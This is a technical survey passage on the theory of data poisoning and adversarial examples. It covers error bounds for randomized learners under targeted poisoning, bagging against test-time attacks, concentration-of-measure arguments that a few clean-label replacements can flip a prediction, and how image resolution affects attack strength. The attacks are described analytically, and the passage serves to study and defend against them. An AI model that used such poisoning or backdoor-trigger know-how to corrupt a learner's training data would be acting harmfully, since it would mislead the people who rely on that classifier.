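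Random choices help a learner resist poisoning. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomized learner can keep its error within about √(Vη) of the best classifier's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better in the worst case. The learner picks a classifier at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of training errors the classifier makes. An equally good learner exists even if the attacker sees all the random choices in advance.

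The square root comes from a problem about guessing a coin toss. The learner sees many past tosses and predicts a new one. The attacker knows the outcome of the new toss and can alter a fraction η of the old ones. To do well on clean data, the learner must almost always predict tails when the chance of heads is √η below one half, and almost always predict heads when it is √η above. The learner's probability of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 over a range of 2√η. The attacker can shift the apparent chance of heads by η, and somewhere in this range that shift changes the learner's probability of predicting heads by on the order of √η.

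With V separate coins, only about 1/V of the training examples concern any given coin. The attacker can put all the poisoned examples among those, which makes the effective poisoned fraction Vη and the excess error √(Vη). For linear classifiers with 784 features and 6 poisoned examples among 60,000, Vη is 7.9% and the excess error is 28%, ignoring constant factors. Enlarging the training set at the same poisoned fraction doesn't remove this excess, because Chornomaz and colleagues show that a single distribution can cause it at infinitely many training-set sizes.

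Learning from clean data takes on the order of V/e² examples to get within e of the best classifier. If n0 is that large, the n/n0 formula gives the same square-root rate. This is consistent with the 51–49 example because Chornomaz and colleagues' rate is for the worst possible coin. An attacker controls a majority vote completely when the coin is almost fair, although the vote resists poisoning well when the split is clear.

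For attacks on the test input alone, Montasser (2026) proves in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that bagging needs only on the order of V/e training examples to reach an error of e. The proof assumes that some classifier in the family is right on every altered input. An earlier bound for a similar problem had a separate term that grew with the number of features. The new bound has no such term, although it still grows with the number of features for linear classifiers, where V is d + 1. The theorem doesn't cover poisoning, but it is relevant to joint defences such as PECAN, whose models have to learn to resist triggers using only small parts of the data.

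### When the training examples are the dimensions

Another argument applies high-dimensional geometry to the training set, treating each of its n examples as one coordinate. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) consider all the clean training sets a defender might collect. A small share of these sets lead the learner to get a given test input wrong. Concentration of measure implies that almost every other set can be turned into one of these by changing only about √n examples.

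An attacker can therefore change the defender's training set into a nearby one that happens to produce the error. To raise the probability of error from p to 1 − q, it is enough to replace

√(n × ln(1/(pq)))

examples. If the learner fails on 1% of clean training sets and the attacker wants it to fail on 99%, that is 743 of 60,000 examples, or 1.2%. For 600,000 examples, it is 2,351, or 0.4%. The number of features plays no part, and every replacement has its correct label, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack.

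The theorem assumes independent training examples and a deterministic learner, although Mahloujifar and colleagues extend it to some failures of randomized learners. The attacker must know the test input and see the whole training set before changing anything. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them.

The initial error p also matters a great deal. Suppose a partition ensemble has 1,000 models, each independently right on the input with probability 80%. The chance that the majority is wrong is then below e^−180, and the formula gives about 3,300 replacements for 60,000 examples. That is more than any certificate from 1,000 models could cover, so the theorem doesn't conflict with large certificates from partition aggregation. The theorem's attack is most effective on inputs where the prediction already depends on which examples the defender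 collected.

### Image size and attacks on the test input

Concentration arguments also predict that high-dimensional test inputs are easy to attack if the data spread smoothly enough through the feature space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues found that photographs don't meet this condition (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, 2026). Each class occupied a tiny share of the space, and that share shrank as resolution increased.

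They then ran experiments, training 192 networks on three image collections, each resized to four resolutions. For the most robust network at each resolution, they found the mean squared change per colour value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. This value fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on AI-generated images as the resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels.

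The measure is an average over all values, and the larger images have 39 times as many. The total l2 length of the change therefore rose by a factor of about 2.6 for the food photographs and 1.3 for the generated images. An attacker who spreads small changes across the whole image can make them fainter on a larger one, but in l2 terms the larger images were slightly harder to attack. None of the networks was trained on poisoned data, so the results apply only to the trigger in a backdoor attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.
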